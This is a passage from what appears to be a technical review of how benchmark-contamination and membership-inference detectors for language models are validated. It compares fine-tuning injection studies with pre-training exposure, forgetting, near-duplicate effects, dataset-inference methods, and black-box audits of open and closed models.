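The models in the first and last rows have the same exposure label for each item, but the inflation is 12 times as large for the first model. The last is the only GSM8K model that ConStat missed with new questions. A detection rate therefore depends on how many heavily trained models the tester includes, and a paper that reports a detection rate should also report the size of the inflation.

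Comparing scores on original and reworded questions reveals only part of the inflation, because a model that has learned an item may also do better on a rewording of it. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) measured this by training four models on the original wording of 100 items. The models gained 25 points on that wording, compared with items they had not trained on, and 19 points on rewordings they had never seen. A detector that compares the two wordings would find only the 6-point difference. By this estimate it would miss 76% of the effect, although the uncertainty is wide (50% to 113%).

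Opoku and Banahene also describe a reanalysis of ConStat's published data by Xiao and Cheng (2026), which supplies some of the missing clean comparisons. It covers 74 fine-tuned Llama 2 models, whereas the original paper has 70 models of two kinds. Xiao and Cheng subtracted each model's accuracy on reworded questions from its accuracy on the originals, then adjusted the result using a clean base model. The adjusted gap was 18.7 points for models trained on the test set and −1.2 points for those trained only on the legitimate training split. This suggests that legitimate training on similar questions does not cause the method to flag a model. The gap was −9.1 points for models trained on a reworded test set, so a tester who looked only for positive gaps would have called them clean.

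The adjustment was necessary because rewording can change a question's difficulty. On HellaSwag, the clean base models scored about 21 points higher on the original questions than on the reworded ones. Without a clean model for comparison, this gap would look like severe contamination.

### What only the matched run reveals

Shihab and colleagues ran a small study with a matched run for every training seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training). Each matched run used the same background text, order, number of steps and settings as the run it was paired with. They started with a 160-million-parameter Pythia model and 400 items from SQuAD, a reading comprehension benchmark. They injected four copies each of 200 items into ordinary text from the Pile and held out the other 200. After 400 training steps, they compared the average log-probability of the two halves. They repeated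 this with five seeds and four kinds of injected material.

| Injected material | Paired contrast (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Exact question and answer | 1.01 |
| Paraphrase | 0.70 |
| Same words in a different order | 0.44 |
| Answer only | −0.01 |

In the contaminated runs alone, the answer-only items also seemed to have a detectable effect, with a difference of 0.19 standard deviations between the halves. But the matched runs, which had not trained on the answers, showed the same difference. Shihab and colleagues attribute it to drift, a change that further training would have caused anyway. Some of it may also come from the random split. With 200 items in each half, the standard error of the difference is about 0.1 standard deviations, so chance alone will sometimes produce a gap of nearly 0.2. The paired contrast between contaminated and matched runs removes both the drift and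 the effect of the split.

In the answer-only runs, the significance test with one seed also raised a false alarm in 31% of trials that contained no injected items, although its intended rate was 5%. Without these checks, a tester could have reported that the detector finds leaked answers.

The result applies to one small model, 200 items and four copies of each, so it does not show that leaked answers are harmless or impossible to detect. The ranking of the four materials is only a rough guide because the amounts of training differed. For example, only 138 of the 200 paraphrases passed the quality checks.

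A matched run can also reveal an effect that a comparison with held-out items misses. In another experiment, Opoku and Banahene trained two small models on the original wording of 60 arithmetic questions and held out 60 similar ones, using ten seeds for each model. Their matched runs included arithmetic practice but none of the 120 questions. They measured how much better each model did on the original wording of all 120 questions than on fresh rewordings.

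For SmolLM2-360M, the exposure raised this advantage by 2.0 points compared with the matched runs (95% interval 0.6 to 3.4). But within the contaminated models, the advantage was 0.5 points smaller for the injected questions than for the held-out ones. The effect had spread to the whole set, perhaps because the models had learned its style. In the other model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the advantage rose by 4.3 points, but the interval included zero.

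When an effect spreads to the held-out items like this, the paired contrast misses it too, because the contrast subtracts their gain from the injected items' gain. A tester should therefore report all four results (both halves in both runs) as well as the contrast. The held-out items are still correctly labeled "unseen", but their scores no longer show how a clean model would perform.

### What an injected label means

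An injected label shows that the contaminated run trained on an item and the matched run did not, but not whether the original model had already seen the item. Shihab and colleagues know that Pythia trained on the Pile, but they do not treat this as proof that it had never seen SQuAD, so they claim to measure only the effect of the additional copies.

The distinction matters for Samuel and colleagues' experiment, which used well-known benchmarks. Before they injected anything, the order test gave a p-value of 0.00 for Big Bench Hard, and the completion test produced four near matches on HumanEval, twice the number needed to flag it. These may be false alarms, or Llama 2 may already have seen both benchmarks. The "0%" beside the three test splits therefore means only that the researchers added nothing, and the splits may still have been contaminated.

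A good detector looks worse than it is if the model saw some of the test items before the fine-tuning. Suppose a model has already seen 80 of a benchmark's 200 items, and a random split puts 40 of them in each half. The tester then fine-tunes the model on one half. A perfect detector flags all 100 items in that half, plus the 40 held-out items that the model had already seen. If the tester labels the whole held-out half clean, the detector appears to have a false positive rate of 40%.

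The detector also flags 40 items in each half in the matched run. This indicates a problem, but not whether the flags are errors or correct detections of earlier exposure. The paired contrast would be (100 − 40) − (40 − 40), or 60 percentage points, even though the detector made no mistakes.

A tester can largely avoid this problem by taking items written after the model's release, splitting them at random, and injecting one half. Neither half can have been in the original training data, and a detector can't use dates to tell the halves apart. Shihab and colleagues describe a similar design as stronger than their own and leave it for future work. They add that the tester must know exactly where the items came from and remove near-copies of older material.

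## Whether fine-tuned contamination resembles the real kind

A tester who injects benchmark items usually wants to know how a detector will perform on another model, which its developer trained in the ordinary way. The tester has to infer that a detector that finds the injected items will also find items that a model picked up during real training. This inference may not hold even when the injection labels are accurate, because real exposure differs from a short fine-tuning run in several ways that affect detection.

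To build their detector, Liu and colleagues fine-tune a copy of a model on some documents, train a classifier to recognise those documents from the copy's internal activations, and then apply the classifier to the original model. *Excess Separability* points out that this assumes fine-tuning and pre-training leave the same kind of mark, which Liu and colleagues did not test. On models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated with one or two copies of the test material, the classifier's AUC was 0.54 and 0.52. Fine-tuning and pre-training may leave different marks, or one or two copies may leave almost no mark.

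### How much of the training data is benchmark material

Fine-tuning studies put a few hundred benchmark items into a small training set, whereas in pre-training the same items are scattered among billions or trillions of tokens. The table compares some experiments with a hypothetical leak into a training set of 10 trillion tokens. Meta reportedly used 15 trillion for Llama 3 70B.

| Case | Stage | Benchmark share of the training data |
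|---|---|---|
| Sela, ten copies of 100 GSM8K problems | fine-tuning | 77% of examples |
| Opoku and Banahene, 100 leaked items | fine-tuning | 10% of examples |
| Schaeffer and colleagues, 100 copies of MATH in the smallest model | pre-training | about 20% of tokens |
| Bordt and colleagues, one copy of 10,000 questions in a 774-million-parameter model | pre-training | 0.003% of tokens |
| One copy of MATH in 10 trillion tokens | hypothetical | 0.000014% of tokens |

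*Scaling Up Membership Inference* (2024) argues that each item influences a model more when the dataset is small, so detection is more likely to succeed after fine-tuning.

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how much this matters. The researchers used OLMo 2 1B, an open model that the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) trained on 4 trillion tokens and then on another 50 billion in a stage called mid-training. They re-ran the mid-training with AI2's own data, order and settings, but swapped new documents into about 0.2% of the positions. The new documents came from 7,814 pairs matched by source, length and difficulty, and a coin flip decided which document in each pair went in. They used AI2's released model as the matched run.

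The main results cover 4,832 pairs of research papers, Wikipedia pages and StackExchange posts that the model had not seen before. On average, a single exposure raised the probability of each token in an inserted document by about 2% more than in its held-out partner, and the inserted document gained more in 85% of pairs.

Detectors that used only the finished model could barely identify the inserted documents. Min-K% had an AUC of 0.53, the best such detector reached 0.57, and none caught more than 1.6% of the documents at a false positive rate of 1%. Even a comparison with the matched run, which no outside auditor has, caught only 3.8%, or 8.8% after adjusting for the noise in each document's score.

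Min-K% does much better on some fine-tuned models. When Sela fully fine-tuned a 410-million-parameter Pythia model for three epochs on data containing one copy each of 100 GSM8K problems, Min-K% distinguished them almost perfectly from 100 held-out problems. With a light form of low-rank adaptation, which trained about 0.2% as many parameters, its accuracy was 60%. The accuracy of Min-K%, like that of CDD, therefore depends on the fine-tuning method.

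Detectors designed for fine-tuned models also have high detection rates. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, detected 46.7% of the news articles used to fine-tune Llama 2 7B, at a false positive rate of 1%. The OLMo 2 experiment used different models, texts and detectors, so we can't attribute the whole gap between 46.7% and 8.8% to fine-tuning. But 46.7% is probably far too high an estimate of the detection rate for text seen once in pre-training.

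A popular benchmark may appear in the training data many times, which makes detection easier. Banaei and colleagues inserted some research papers repeatedly and again compared the model with its matched run.

| Times inserted | Papers detected at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 4 | 41% |
| 8 | 79% |

Each row for repeated papers uses about 100 pairs, so one or two held-out papers set the threshold and the percentages are rough. The pattern still suggests that a detector's success depends heavily on how often the model saw an item, which outsiders do not know for a closed model.

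Weak evidence about single items can also add up over a benchmark. With the matched run as the comparison, 13 pairs were enough to detect a single exposure to the whole group with 80% power. Using the published model from just before mid-training instead took 87 pairs. Both figures depend on matched controls, which are hard to get for an existing benchmark.

### When the model sees it

Fine-tuning normally puts the benchmark items at the end of training, whereas in pre-training a model may see an item and then train on trillions of tokens of other text.

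Bordt and colleagues tested how much a model forgets inserted benchmark questions as training continues. They measured training length in multiples of the "Chinchilla" amount, a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter, or 2.5 billion tokens for their 124-million-parameter model. They inserted the questions up to 144 times each during the second multiple, then continued training on fresh text. After one more multiple, the model still scored higher on the inserted questions than on held-out ones. After five, the difference was gone, even for questions it had seen 144 times.

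They found the same tendency in a larger model, a partly trained OLMo-7B. Training it on four copies each of four benchmarks raised its scores by an average of 17 percentage points. They then continued its ordinary training for 13% of the remaining time, and 87% of the gain disappeared. Scores on two of the benchmarks were no longer measurably inflated, while the other two were still about 2 points too high.

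*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the small-model experiment with the same questions and also found strong forgetting, but the questions seen 144 times kept a statistically significant advantage after five multiples. The researchers suspect that this group of questions was easier for the model. If so, the result shows that the effect of a poorly balanced split can look like lasting contamination.

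Two findings from Bordt and colleagues complicate the comparison with fine-tuning. When they kept repeating the same 100 million tokens instead of using fresh text, the model eventually stopped forgetting. Fine-tuning usually repeats a small dataset over several epochs, so the model may forget less than the amount of training suggests. The model also remembered questions best when the copies were spread evenly through training, and less well when they were bunched near the end. The same number of copies could therefore be easier to detect when scattered through pre-training than when placed together.

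Banaei and colleagues scored individual documents at regular intervals during mid-training. The table shows how much more probable each token became in an inserted document than in its held-out partner.

| When the model saw the document | Increase soon afterwards | Share of the effect left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| First 4,000 of 23,852 updates | 8.8% | 21% |
| After update 20,000 | 2.2% | 82% |

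Early documents had a larger effect at first because the learning rate was higher, but the model then had longer to forget them. By the end, early and late documents both had an advantage of about 1.8%, so looking only at the finished model would show no sign of forgetting. A fine-tuning test, by contrast, measures the effect soon after exposure, when it is close to its peak.

Nobody has run experiments like these on the largest models. Bordt and colleagues estimate from the training settings that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the data from the first 40% of its training, and Llama 3 405B the data from the first 10%. This estimate assumes that a model forgets an item at least as fast as later updates shrink the item's direct contribution to the weights. That held in their small model, but they did not test it in Llama 3.

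### What later training does to the traces

A contaminated model may still retain the test information after its score returns to normal. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, gave four models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters another 25 billion tokens of pre-training. They put five copies of the GSM8K test set and of MBPP, a set of Python problems, into the first 2 billion tokens. By the end, the contaminated models scored about the same as clean ones.

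They then trained the contaminated and clean models on the benchmarks' legitimate training splits, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In nearly every case the contaminated models now scored more than 2 points higher than the clean ones, and the largest gap was 4 points. With about 1,300 GSM8K test questions, the margin of error on such a gap is 3 to 4 points by their formula. The pattern across models is therefore more convincing than any single result, and each condition had one training run. Still, a detector that looks for inflated scores could have found nothing before this post-training and something after it, even though the exposure labels had not changed.

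Later training can also weaken the traces of contamination. Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their pre-trained models on the MATH training split. Models that had been trained on fewer than 10 copies of the test set became better at predicting its solutions, while those trained on more than 10 copies became worse because they lost some of what they had memorised. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* that reinforcement learning after contamination can weaken the signals that detectors use.

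This does not always happen to the same degree. Banaei and colleagues put both of their OLMo 2 models through AI2's full post-training, including reinforcement learning, and 89% of the average effect of exposure remained. Public versions of closed models have usually had extensive post-training, so a tester who stops after injection leaves out a step that can change the result in either direction.

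### Whether the effect spreads beyond the leaked wording

Some detectors compare a model's scores on original and reworded questions. They work only if exposure raises scores more on the original questions than on the reworded ones, and the size of this gap differs greatly between experiments.

In Schaeffer and colleagues' models, which had 34 to 344 million parameters, the effect of contamination depended entirely on the exact wording of the questions, so a comparison with reworded questions would have revealed all of it.

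The fine-tuned models in Opoku and Banahene's experiment behaved very differently. As the previous section described, an estimated 76% of their gain carried over to rewordings they had never seen, and an audit by rewording cannot detect that share. The researchers registered the design in advance, used models from four families and trained each model four times. The table gives each model's average gain compared with questions it had not trained on.

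| Model | Gain on leaked wording (points) | Gain on unseen rewordings (points) | Difference an audit would see (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 46.0 | 36.1 | 9.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.3 | 15.4 | 8.9 |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | 18.0 | 21.3 | −3.3 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 12.5 | 4.0 | 8.5 |

An audit of StableLM would have given a result in the wrong direction, even though the leak raised its accuracy by 18 points. The figure for OLMo is partly a side effect of fine-tuning. In OLMo's first run, accuracy on questions it had not trained on fell by 34 points, and much of its apparent gain arose because accuracy on the leaked questions did not fall in the same way.

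The training stage or the models' abilities may explain why the effect spread in one experiment but not the other. Even Schaeffer and colleagues' clean models could solve almost none of the problems, so they had little ability to apply a memorised solution to a reworded problem. The four fine-tuned models were larger and had already learned to follow instructions. In this respect they are closer to current closed models, although still far smaller.

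Kocyigit and Yildirim provide some evidence that the effects of exposure in pre-training can also spread beyond the leaked problems. After reinforcement learning, their contaminated models did better than clean ones on both GSM8K and GSM-Plus. They see this as a general improvement in reasoning, because they had not leaked GSM-Plus. But GSM-Plus consists of edited GSM8K problems, so the gain may partly come from the leaked originals.

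The effect can also extend to items that the model never saw in any wording, as with the held-out questions in Opoku and Banahene's SmolLM2-360M experiment. If the label is meant to indicate score inflation, it is wrong to call such items clean.

This also happens outside fine-tuning. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the probability of each token in the held-out research papers rose by about 4%, although the model had trained on none of them. For the inserted papers, it rose by only about 2% more. For held-out Wikipedia pages and StackExchange posts, the increase was about 1% or less. Most of the inserted text came from research papers, so the model had probably become better at predicting papers in general. If an auditor compared the model with an older version and had no held-out papers to check against, most of the apparent evidence of exposure would come from this general change.

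Bordt and colleagues found that all the commonly used benchmarks they examined had questions that were almost identical or that gave away another question's answer. A random split can put one question from such a pair in the injected half and the other in the held-out half, so the model has in effect seen both. Bordt and colleagues removed such questions before training.

### The form of the leak

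An injected item may also take a different form from a real leak, and small differences can matter. Opoku and Banahene tried to contaminate StableLM-2-1.6B with 100 science questions from ARC. In their first attempt, each training example contained the question, the list of options and the letter of the correct answer, and accuracy on these questions fell by 18 points.

The cause was the scoring method. The scoring program checked which option's text the model gave the highest probability as a continuation of the question, without showing it a list of options. Training on letters had taught the model to favour whichever option came first in the list.

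They then fine-tuned the model on each question followed by the text of the correct answer, and accuracy rose by 49 points compared with held-out questions. It rose by 51 points when the question was reworded but the options were unchanged, so an audit that looked for a drop in accuracy on those versions would have missed the contamination. When they reworded the options as well, the gain was about 20 points.

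They say the first attempt failed to plant any contamination. But if contamination means exposure, the model was contaminated both times. A benchmark score can fall after exposure if the training and the test use different formats, as with the WinoGrande items in *Hubble*.

Real leaks may also contain rewritten answers. Samuel and colleagues argue that this makes contamination during fine-tuning harder to detect than contamination during pre-training, since developers often replace short answers with worked solutions. This is plausible, and none of their five detectors consistently tracked the amount of contamination they had injected. But they did not train a second model on the original answers, so their results do not show how much the rewriting mattered.

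They also argue that pre-training shows a model the same text repeatedly, through overlapping windows, while fine-tuning shows it only a few times. This is not true of every model. OLMo 2, for example, trained on non-overlapping blocks of 4,096 tokens. Banaei and colleagues placed each document at the start of a block and scored it the same way, which makes detection easier than it would be for a benchmark question in the middle of a long web page.

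### Small models as stand-ins

Most injection studies use models with far fewer parameters than the closed models they are meant to represent. Larger models learn more from the same exposure. When Bordt and colleagues trained models on 7 billion tokens that included four copies of each question, scores rose by 5 points for a model with 124 million parameters and 20 points for one with 1.6 billion. Developers also train larger models on more data, which has the opposite effect. In Bordt and colleagues' OLMo experiments, a model with 5.9 times as many parameters needed about 5.9 times as many tokens to forget the same share.

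A detector's accuracy can depend on the size of the model it is tested on. CDD looks for very similar answers to repeated prompts, so it depends on word-for-word memorisation, which is more common in larger models. Sela tested it on models fine-tuned for 20 epochs using low-rank adaptation, with ten copies of each item. Its accuracy was 64% on a 70-million-parameter model, 77% at 160 million and 93% at 410 million. Testing only the smallest model would have understated how well CDD works on the larger ones.

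*Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) warns that results from small models and small datasets do not reliably carry over to modern language models. In its tests on pre-trained models, a strong detector could beat chance where weaker ones based on fine-tuning had struggled. That detector compares the model with reference models, so it is of little use for a closed model that nobody else can reproduce.

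### Exposure that testers discard

Testers tend to keep the injected models in which contamination had a clear effect. Opoku and Banahene required the leak in their ARC experiment to raise accuracy by at least 5 points before analysing its spread, and they left out three earlier attempts that had no effect. These choices make sense in a study of how score inflation spreads, but in a test of exposure detectors they would remove the hardest cases and make the detection rate look too high.

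Such cases may be common in real training. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment, models that had seen up to 10 copies of MATH scored about the same on the test as clean models. Yet at almost every model size, one copy made the test solutions noticeably more predictable to the model. A gray-box detector could have used this trace, but one based only on scores would have missed it.

A tester who wants a realistic detection rate should decide in advance how many copies of the test data to include and how much later training to do, and should report every run. If exposure had no visible effect on a model, the tester should count it as a missed case when measuring detection of exposure and as a clean case when measuring detection of inflated scores.

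### What a test on a fine-tuned model can show

Unlike release dates or found data, injection lets the tester choose at random which items the model trains on. According to *Excess Separability*, random injection is the only design in which the two groups are exactly comparable. With a matched run, the tester can also show that training on the items caused the detector's response. Bordt, Schaeffer, Banaei and their colleagues all used injection during pre-training, so the doubts in this section are mostly about short fine-tuning runs on small models.

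A detector's failure on an easy case is often more informative than its success. In Sela's test, which used full fine-tuning on GSM8K with five copies of each item, CDD was 51% accurate, while perplexity separated seen from unseen items almost perfectly. The training had therefore left a detectable signal that CDD missed, and CDD is unlikely to do better on a similar model that saw the items once, early in pre-training. If every detector had failed, the result would be much less informative, because the training might have left nothing to detect.

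Even this argument has limits, because CDD could still work on a much larger model that memorises more, and an injected case with rewritten answers may be harder to detect than a real leak of the original file. The tester has to show that the injected case was at least as easy as the real one in the ways that affect detection.

The table sets out what different results on a fine-tuned model imply for a closed one.

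| Result on the fine-tuned model | Reasonable conclusion | Conclusion that does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| The detector finds most injected items | It can find heavy, recent exposure in the same format | It finds the same share of items seen in pre-training |
| It misses items that other detectors find | It will probably miss lighter exposure in similar models | It will fail on much larger models |
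| No detector finds the items | This exposure left no trace that these detectors can use | The detectors would miss all real contamination |
| Scores on original and reworded questions are equal | The original wording gives the model no measurable advantage | The model has not benefited from exposure |

Fine-tuning is a much better imitation when the suspected leak happened in post-training. At that stage, developers train a finished base model on questions and answers, often for only a few epochs, and little further training may follow. If they accidentally included benchmark questions, the leak could resemble an injection study in dose, timing and format. A tester can make the study more realistic by mixing the benchmark items into a large instruction dataset and using a model as close as possible in size to the suspect one. The study would still not give the detector's error rate on the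 closed model, since outsiders do not know how large its post-training dataset was or what training followed the leak.

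## Labels from models whose training data are known

Fine-tuning shows how a detector handles exposure that the tester arranged. To test it on exposure from ordinary training, the tester needs a model whose developer has published the training data, so that anyone can check whether a text was included.

### Looking up an item

The best-known example is Pythia, which consists of two series of eight models each (*Pythia*, 2023). One series was trained on the Pile (300 billion tokens) and the other on a copy with near-duplicate documents removed (207 billion). The developers also released the order of the training data and 154 saved versions of the models from different points in training (*Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks*, 2024). A tester can therefore find out whether a model was trained on a text and, if so, at what point in training.

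Pythia went through pre-training only. AI2's more recent OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 come with the data from pre-training, mid-training and post-training, and according to *OLMo-Detect* they are the only open models with complete data for all three stages.

*OLMo-Detect* also looks up its texts carefully. For the unseen half of the test, the researchers took texts from the same sources as OLMo 2's training data. They then searched the training data for each text's 13-grams using infini-gram, an index that finds word sequences of any length in very large corpora. They counted a text as unseen only if fewer than 20% of its 13-grams were in the training data. They chose seen texts that matched the unseen ones in length and vocabulary, and where possible in date and quality. A text-only classifier could not tell the two halves apart (AUC 0.48 to 0.52).

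With these labels, the best of 18 detectors had an average AUC of only 0.68. Mathematics problems such as those in GSM8K were much easier to detect than other material. The researchers could not run the test on arXiv papers or on a collection of mathematical proofs and code, because every candidate for the unseen half overlapped too much with the training data.

Published data can also leave details of a model's training uncertain. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) left out the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model because its saved versions might not match the published order of the data. The researchers also checked with Pythia's developers that the models had not been trained on the Pile's validation set.

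### Near-copies in the training data

Even when training data are published, an exact search can miss reworded items. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) lists 36 benchmark questions that were flagged only by a softer search, which accepts similar words as well as identical ones. The researchers checked the matches by hand and classed several as semantic contamination, including one about the difference between direct and alternating current. OLMo 3's developers tried hard to filter out duplicates, but *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* still found many items in the model's training data with the same meaning as benchmark questions.

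Near-copies can make a detector's false positive rate look low when it is not. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, studied this with news articles that exist in several slightly different versions. They fine-tuned copies of Pythia 2.8B, varying at random which articles went into the training data. They tested LiRA, which compares a model's score on a text with the scores of other models trained with and without that text. They set its threshold for a 1% false positive rate when neither the article nor any other version of it was in the training data. When the model had trained on another version but not on the article itself, LiRA flagged the article 99.7% of the time.

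After the researchers removed the closest copies with a standard duplicate filter and retrained the models, a simpler detector still flagged more than 90% of the articles that had less similar versions in the data, although it was meant to flag only 5%. When those versions were rewordings that shared few words with the original, it flagged 10%.

A few near-copies can inflate a detector's measured false-positive rate. If 10% of a benchmark's "unseen" items had near-copies in the training data, a detector that flags 99.7% of those items and 1% of the rest would flag 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 99.7%, or about 11%, of all the "unseen" items.

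Those extra flags are errors only if the label's matching rule excludes close variants. A tester who can search the corpus can report the false positive rate with and without close variants counted as matches. Dropping every overlapping item is a poor alternative, because it would create the kind of shift that Meeus and colleagues found in a filtered dataset.

### Three methods on 25 models

Zarzecki and colleagues used models with known training data to test three gray-box methods under conditions closer to those of a real audit. Each method produces one result for a whole dataset, not for single items.

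LLM Dataset Inference compares the suspect dataset with one that the model has not seen. The auditor calculates several likelihood scores for each text and uses some of the texts to learn how best to combine the scores. A statistical test on the remaining texts then shows whether the suspect texts score more like training data than the unseen texts do. The result is valid only if the two datasets come from the same distribution.

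Post-Hoc Dataset Inference is meant for auditors who have no unseen dataset to compare with the suspect one. They train a text generator on part of the suspect dataset, then use it to write new endings for the remaining texts. The model under test cannot have seen these synthetic endings, though it may have seen the real ones. Because synthetic text also differs from real text in itself, auditors train two classifiers to tell the endings apart, one on the text alone and one on the text plus the model's likelihood scores. If adding the scores improves the classification, the method flags the dataset.

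CoDeC's score is the share of items on which the model loses confidence when another item from the same dataset comes first. A dataset is classed as contaminated if its score is above 80% and clean if it is below 60%, and anything in between is inconclusive.

The 25 models had up to 27 billion parameters, and 21 of them were instruction-tuned. Of 335 verdicts, 201 were correct (60%). The table gives the number of correct verdicts for each task.

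| Task | LLM Dataset Inference | Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | CoDeC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, four parts of the Pile | 28 of 32 | 12 of 32 | 16 of 32 |
| OLMo 2, three benchmarks | 12 of 18 | 13 of 15 | 9 of 18 |
| Medical models | 18 of 28 | not tested | 11 of 28 |
| Polish-language models | 47 of 66 | not tested | 35 of 66 |
| All tasks | 105 of 144 | 25 of 47 | 71 of 144 |

The OLMo 2 results look better than they are because most of the cases were clean. The model had trained on the training split of GSM8K, but by the researchers' labels it had not seen GSM8K's test split or either split of MMLU or DROP. A method that never flagged anything would have been right in 15 of the 18 cases. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference could run on 15 cases, and never flagging anything would have been right in 12 of them. It flagged one of the three contaminated cases and none of the clean ones.

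LLM Dataset Inference flagged the training splits of all three benchmarks at all three model sizes, which gave three correct detections and six false positives. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that the training and test splits of MMLU and DROP differ in difficulty, style or construction, and that these differences caused the false positives. An auditor of a closed model would face the same risk, because a benchmark's other split is often the only comparison available.

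Some of the six labels may be wrong. OLMo 2's mid-training data included FLAN, a collection of older datasets rewritten as instructions, and the original FLAN contained DROP's training questions. A search of the mid-training data would show whether those questions were still there. If they were, the flags on DROP were correct.

Post-Hoc Dataset Inference failed on Pythia because the synthetic endings were too easy to recognise. Zarzecki and colleagues had limited each dataset to 2,000 texts, about the size of a benchmark, which were too few to train a good generator. A text-only classifier told real endings from synthetic ones with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.90, and adding the model's scores barely helped. The method missed all 16 splits that Pythia had seen and wrongly flagged 4 of the 16 it had not, so 12 of its 32 verdicts were correct.

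The researchers repeated this test with endings from a generator trained on nearly the full datasets. The text-only AUC fell to between 0.51 and 0.57, and the method classified 23 of 32 splits correctly. It no longer raised false alarms, but it still missed 9 of the 16 seen splits. Most benchmarks contain too little text to reach even this accuracy.

CoDeC gave nearly equal scores to the training and test splits of the same dataset. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, it mistakenly cleared the GSM8K training split and flagged the test split as contaminated. Yet *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026), the paper by CoDeC's developers, reports that it separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUC of 99.9% on 13 open models.

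These results are compatible, because the datasets that Zawalski and colleagues used as unseen appeared after the models' training cut-offs and were mostly different kinds of text. CoDeC seems to detect whether a model is familiar with a kind of text. When Zawalski and colleagues tracked its scores during the training of OLMo 7B, the scores for the training datasets had almost reached their final levels after about 2% of training, before the model had been trained on most of the texts in those datasets. They accept that a high score does not prove that a dataset was in the training data, since training on closely related data can also produce a high score.

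The methods were also inconsistent on specialised models. LLM Dataset Inference never flagged an unseen split of a medical benchmark, but it flagged only 4 of the 14 splits that the models had trained on. On the Polish models, it flagged a set of alignment data as training data for all five base versions, though none had been trained on it.

Zarzecki and colleagues then applied LLM Dataset Inference and CoDeC to Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2, whose developers have not fully disclosed their training data. LLM Dataset Inference flagged the GSM8K training split for Qwen 3 and Llama 3.2 but not for Gemma 3, so the researchers infer that Gemma 3 was probably not trained on it. The missing flag is weak evidence, because the same method missed 10 of the 14 splits that the medical models had been trained on.

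### A detector that did not transfer to closed models

Lau and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether detectors that work on open models also work on closed ones. Their detector uses the same idea as CoDeC but needs only black-box access. The auditor has the model predict the next token of a truncated document, first from that document alone and then with three similar documents from the same dataset placed before it. The added documents can correct a wrong prediction or spoil a right one. They mostly help when the model has not seen the text in training, but more often interfere with what it has memorised when it has. The score is the share of changed predictions that changed for the worse.

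Only about 10% of positions in a text change, so checking every position would waste most of the queries. The detector instead checks at most 16 positions per document, all where the preceding words also occur in the added documents. Auditing 100 documents takes at most 3,200 queries.

On 11 open base models with up to 14 billion parameters, the mean AUC for separating seen from unseen datasets was 0.952. Most of the unseen datasets were newer than the models, and a text-only classifier reached 0.718, so dates and subject matter could account for some of the result. The researchers checked this by fine-tuning 14 models on randomly chosen datasets, and the AUC fell to 0.858, still well above chance. A likelihood method that corrects for how easily a text compresses fell from 0.759 to 0.550 in the same check.

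In another experiment, researchers fine-tuned Pythia on GSM8K, a set of Python problems, both, or neither. When the model had trained on only one dataset, the detector gave that dataset a high score, and when it had trained on both or neither, the two scores were about equal.

Thresholds set on some open models also worked on others. Lau and colleagues set the threshold for each model using only the other models, and the detector correctly flagged 116 of 129 seen datasets and wrongly flagged 9 of 179 unseen ones. An auditor could reasonably have expected the detector to work on a closed model too.

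The researchers then tested the detector on Kimi K2.6, two DeepSeek models and two Claude models through their APIs. They had no labels for these models, so they compared material from 2026 with older texts that were probably in the models' training data. A higher score in the table suggests contamination.

| Dataset | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, from the Pile | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
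| Medical papers, from the Pile | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| GSM8K | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| MMLU | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Reddit posts from 2026 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| AIME 2026 problems | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The older texts did not score clearly higher than the new material. Wikipedia is almost certainly in the training data of all three models, but on DeepSeek-V3 it scored below both sets of new material. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro it scored about 0.1 higher than both, a difference within the margin of error.

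Lau and colleagues attribute the weak signal partly to the models' ability. Extra text can correct only predictions that were already wrong. In an audit of 1,600 positions, the added documents could correct 640 predictions for a model that is right 60% of the time, but only 32 for a model that is right 98% of the time. If extra text also rarely causes new errors in the stronger model, the score depends on a handful of changes and the auditor can learn little from it. The problem is worst for familiar prose and structured benchmarks such as MMLU, and it will grow as models improve.

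Other causes may have contributed. The training cut-offs of Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are not public, so these models may have seen some of the 2026 material. Only 25 AIME problems were long enough to use. Kimi's API also did not allow fully predictable output, but this probably had a small effect, since adding even more randomness to the output of open models lowered the single-document AUC only from 0.81 to 0.77.

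The Claude audits failed for a different reason. The detector needs the model to continue a text, so the researchers presented the text as the beginning of the model's own reply. Without the added documents, however, Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 answered as a chat assistant about 93% of the time. They produced the correct next token at about 1% of positions, compared with 73% for open models tested with the same format. The scores therefore mostly reflected when the models stopped acting as assistants. Wikipedia scored 0.86 on Opus and 0.11 on Sonnet, and Opus's score of 1.00 on a set of competition problems came from three changed predictions in one document. Lau and colleagues do not treat any of the Claude scores as evidence of contamination.

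Some providers no longer let users write the start of the model's reply on newer models, so this kind of audit may not be possible on those models. An AUC from open base models is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector works on a closed model until the auditor has checked that the detector's basic measurement still works through the API.

### Models trained in pairs

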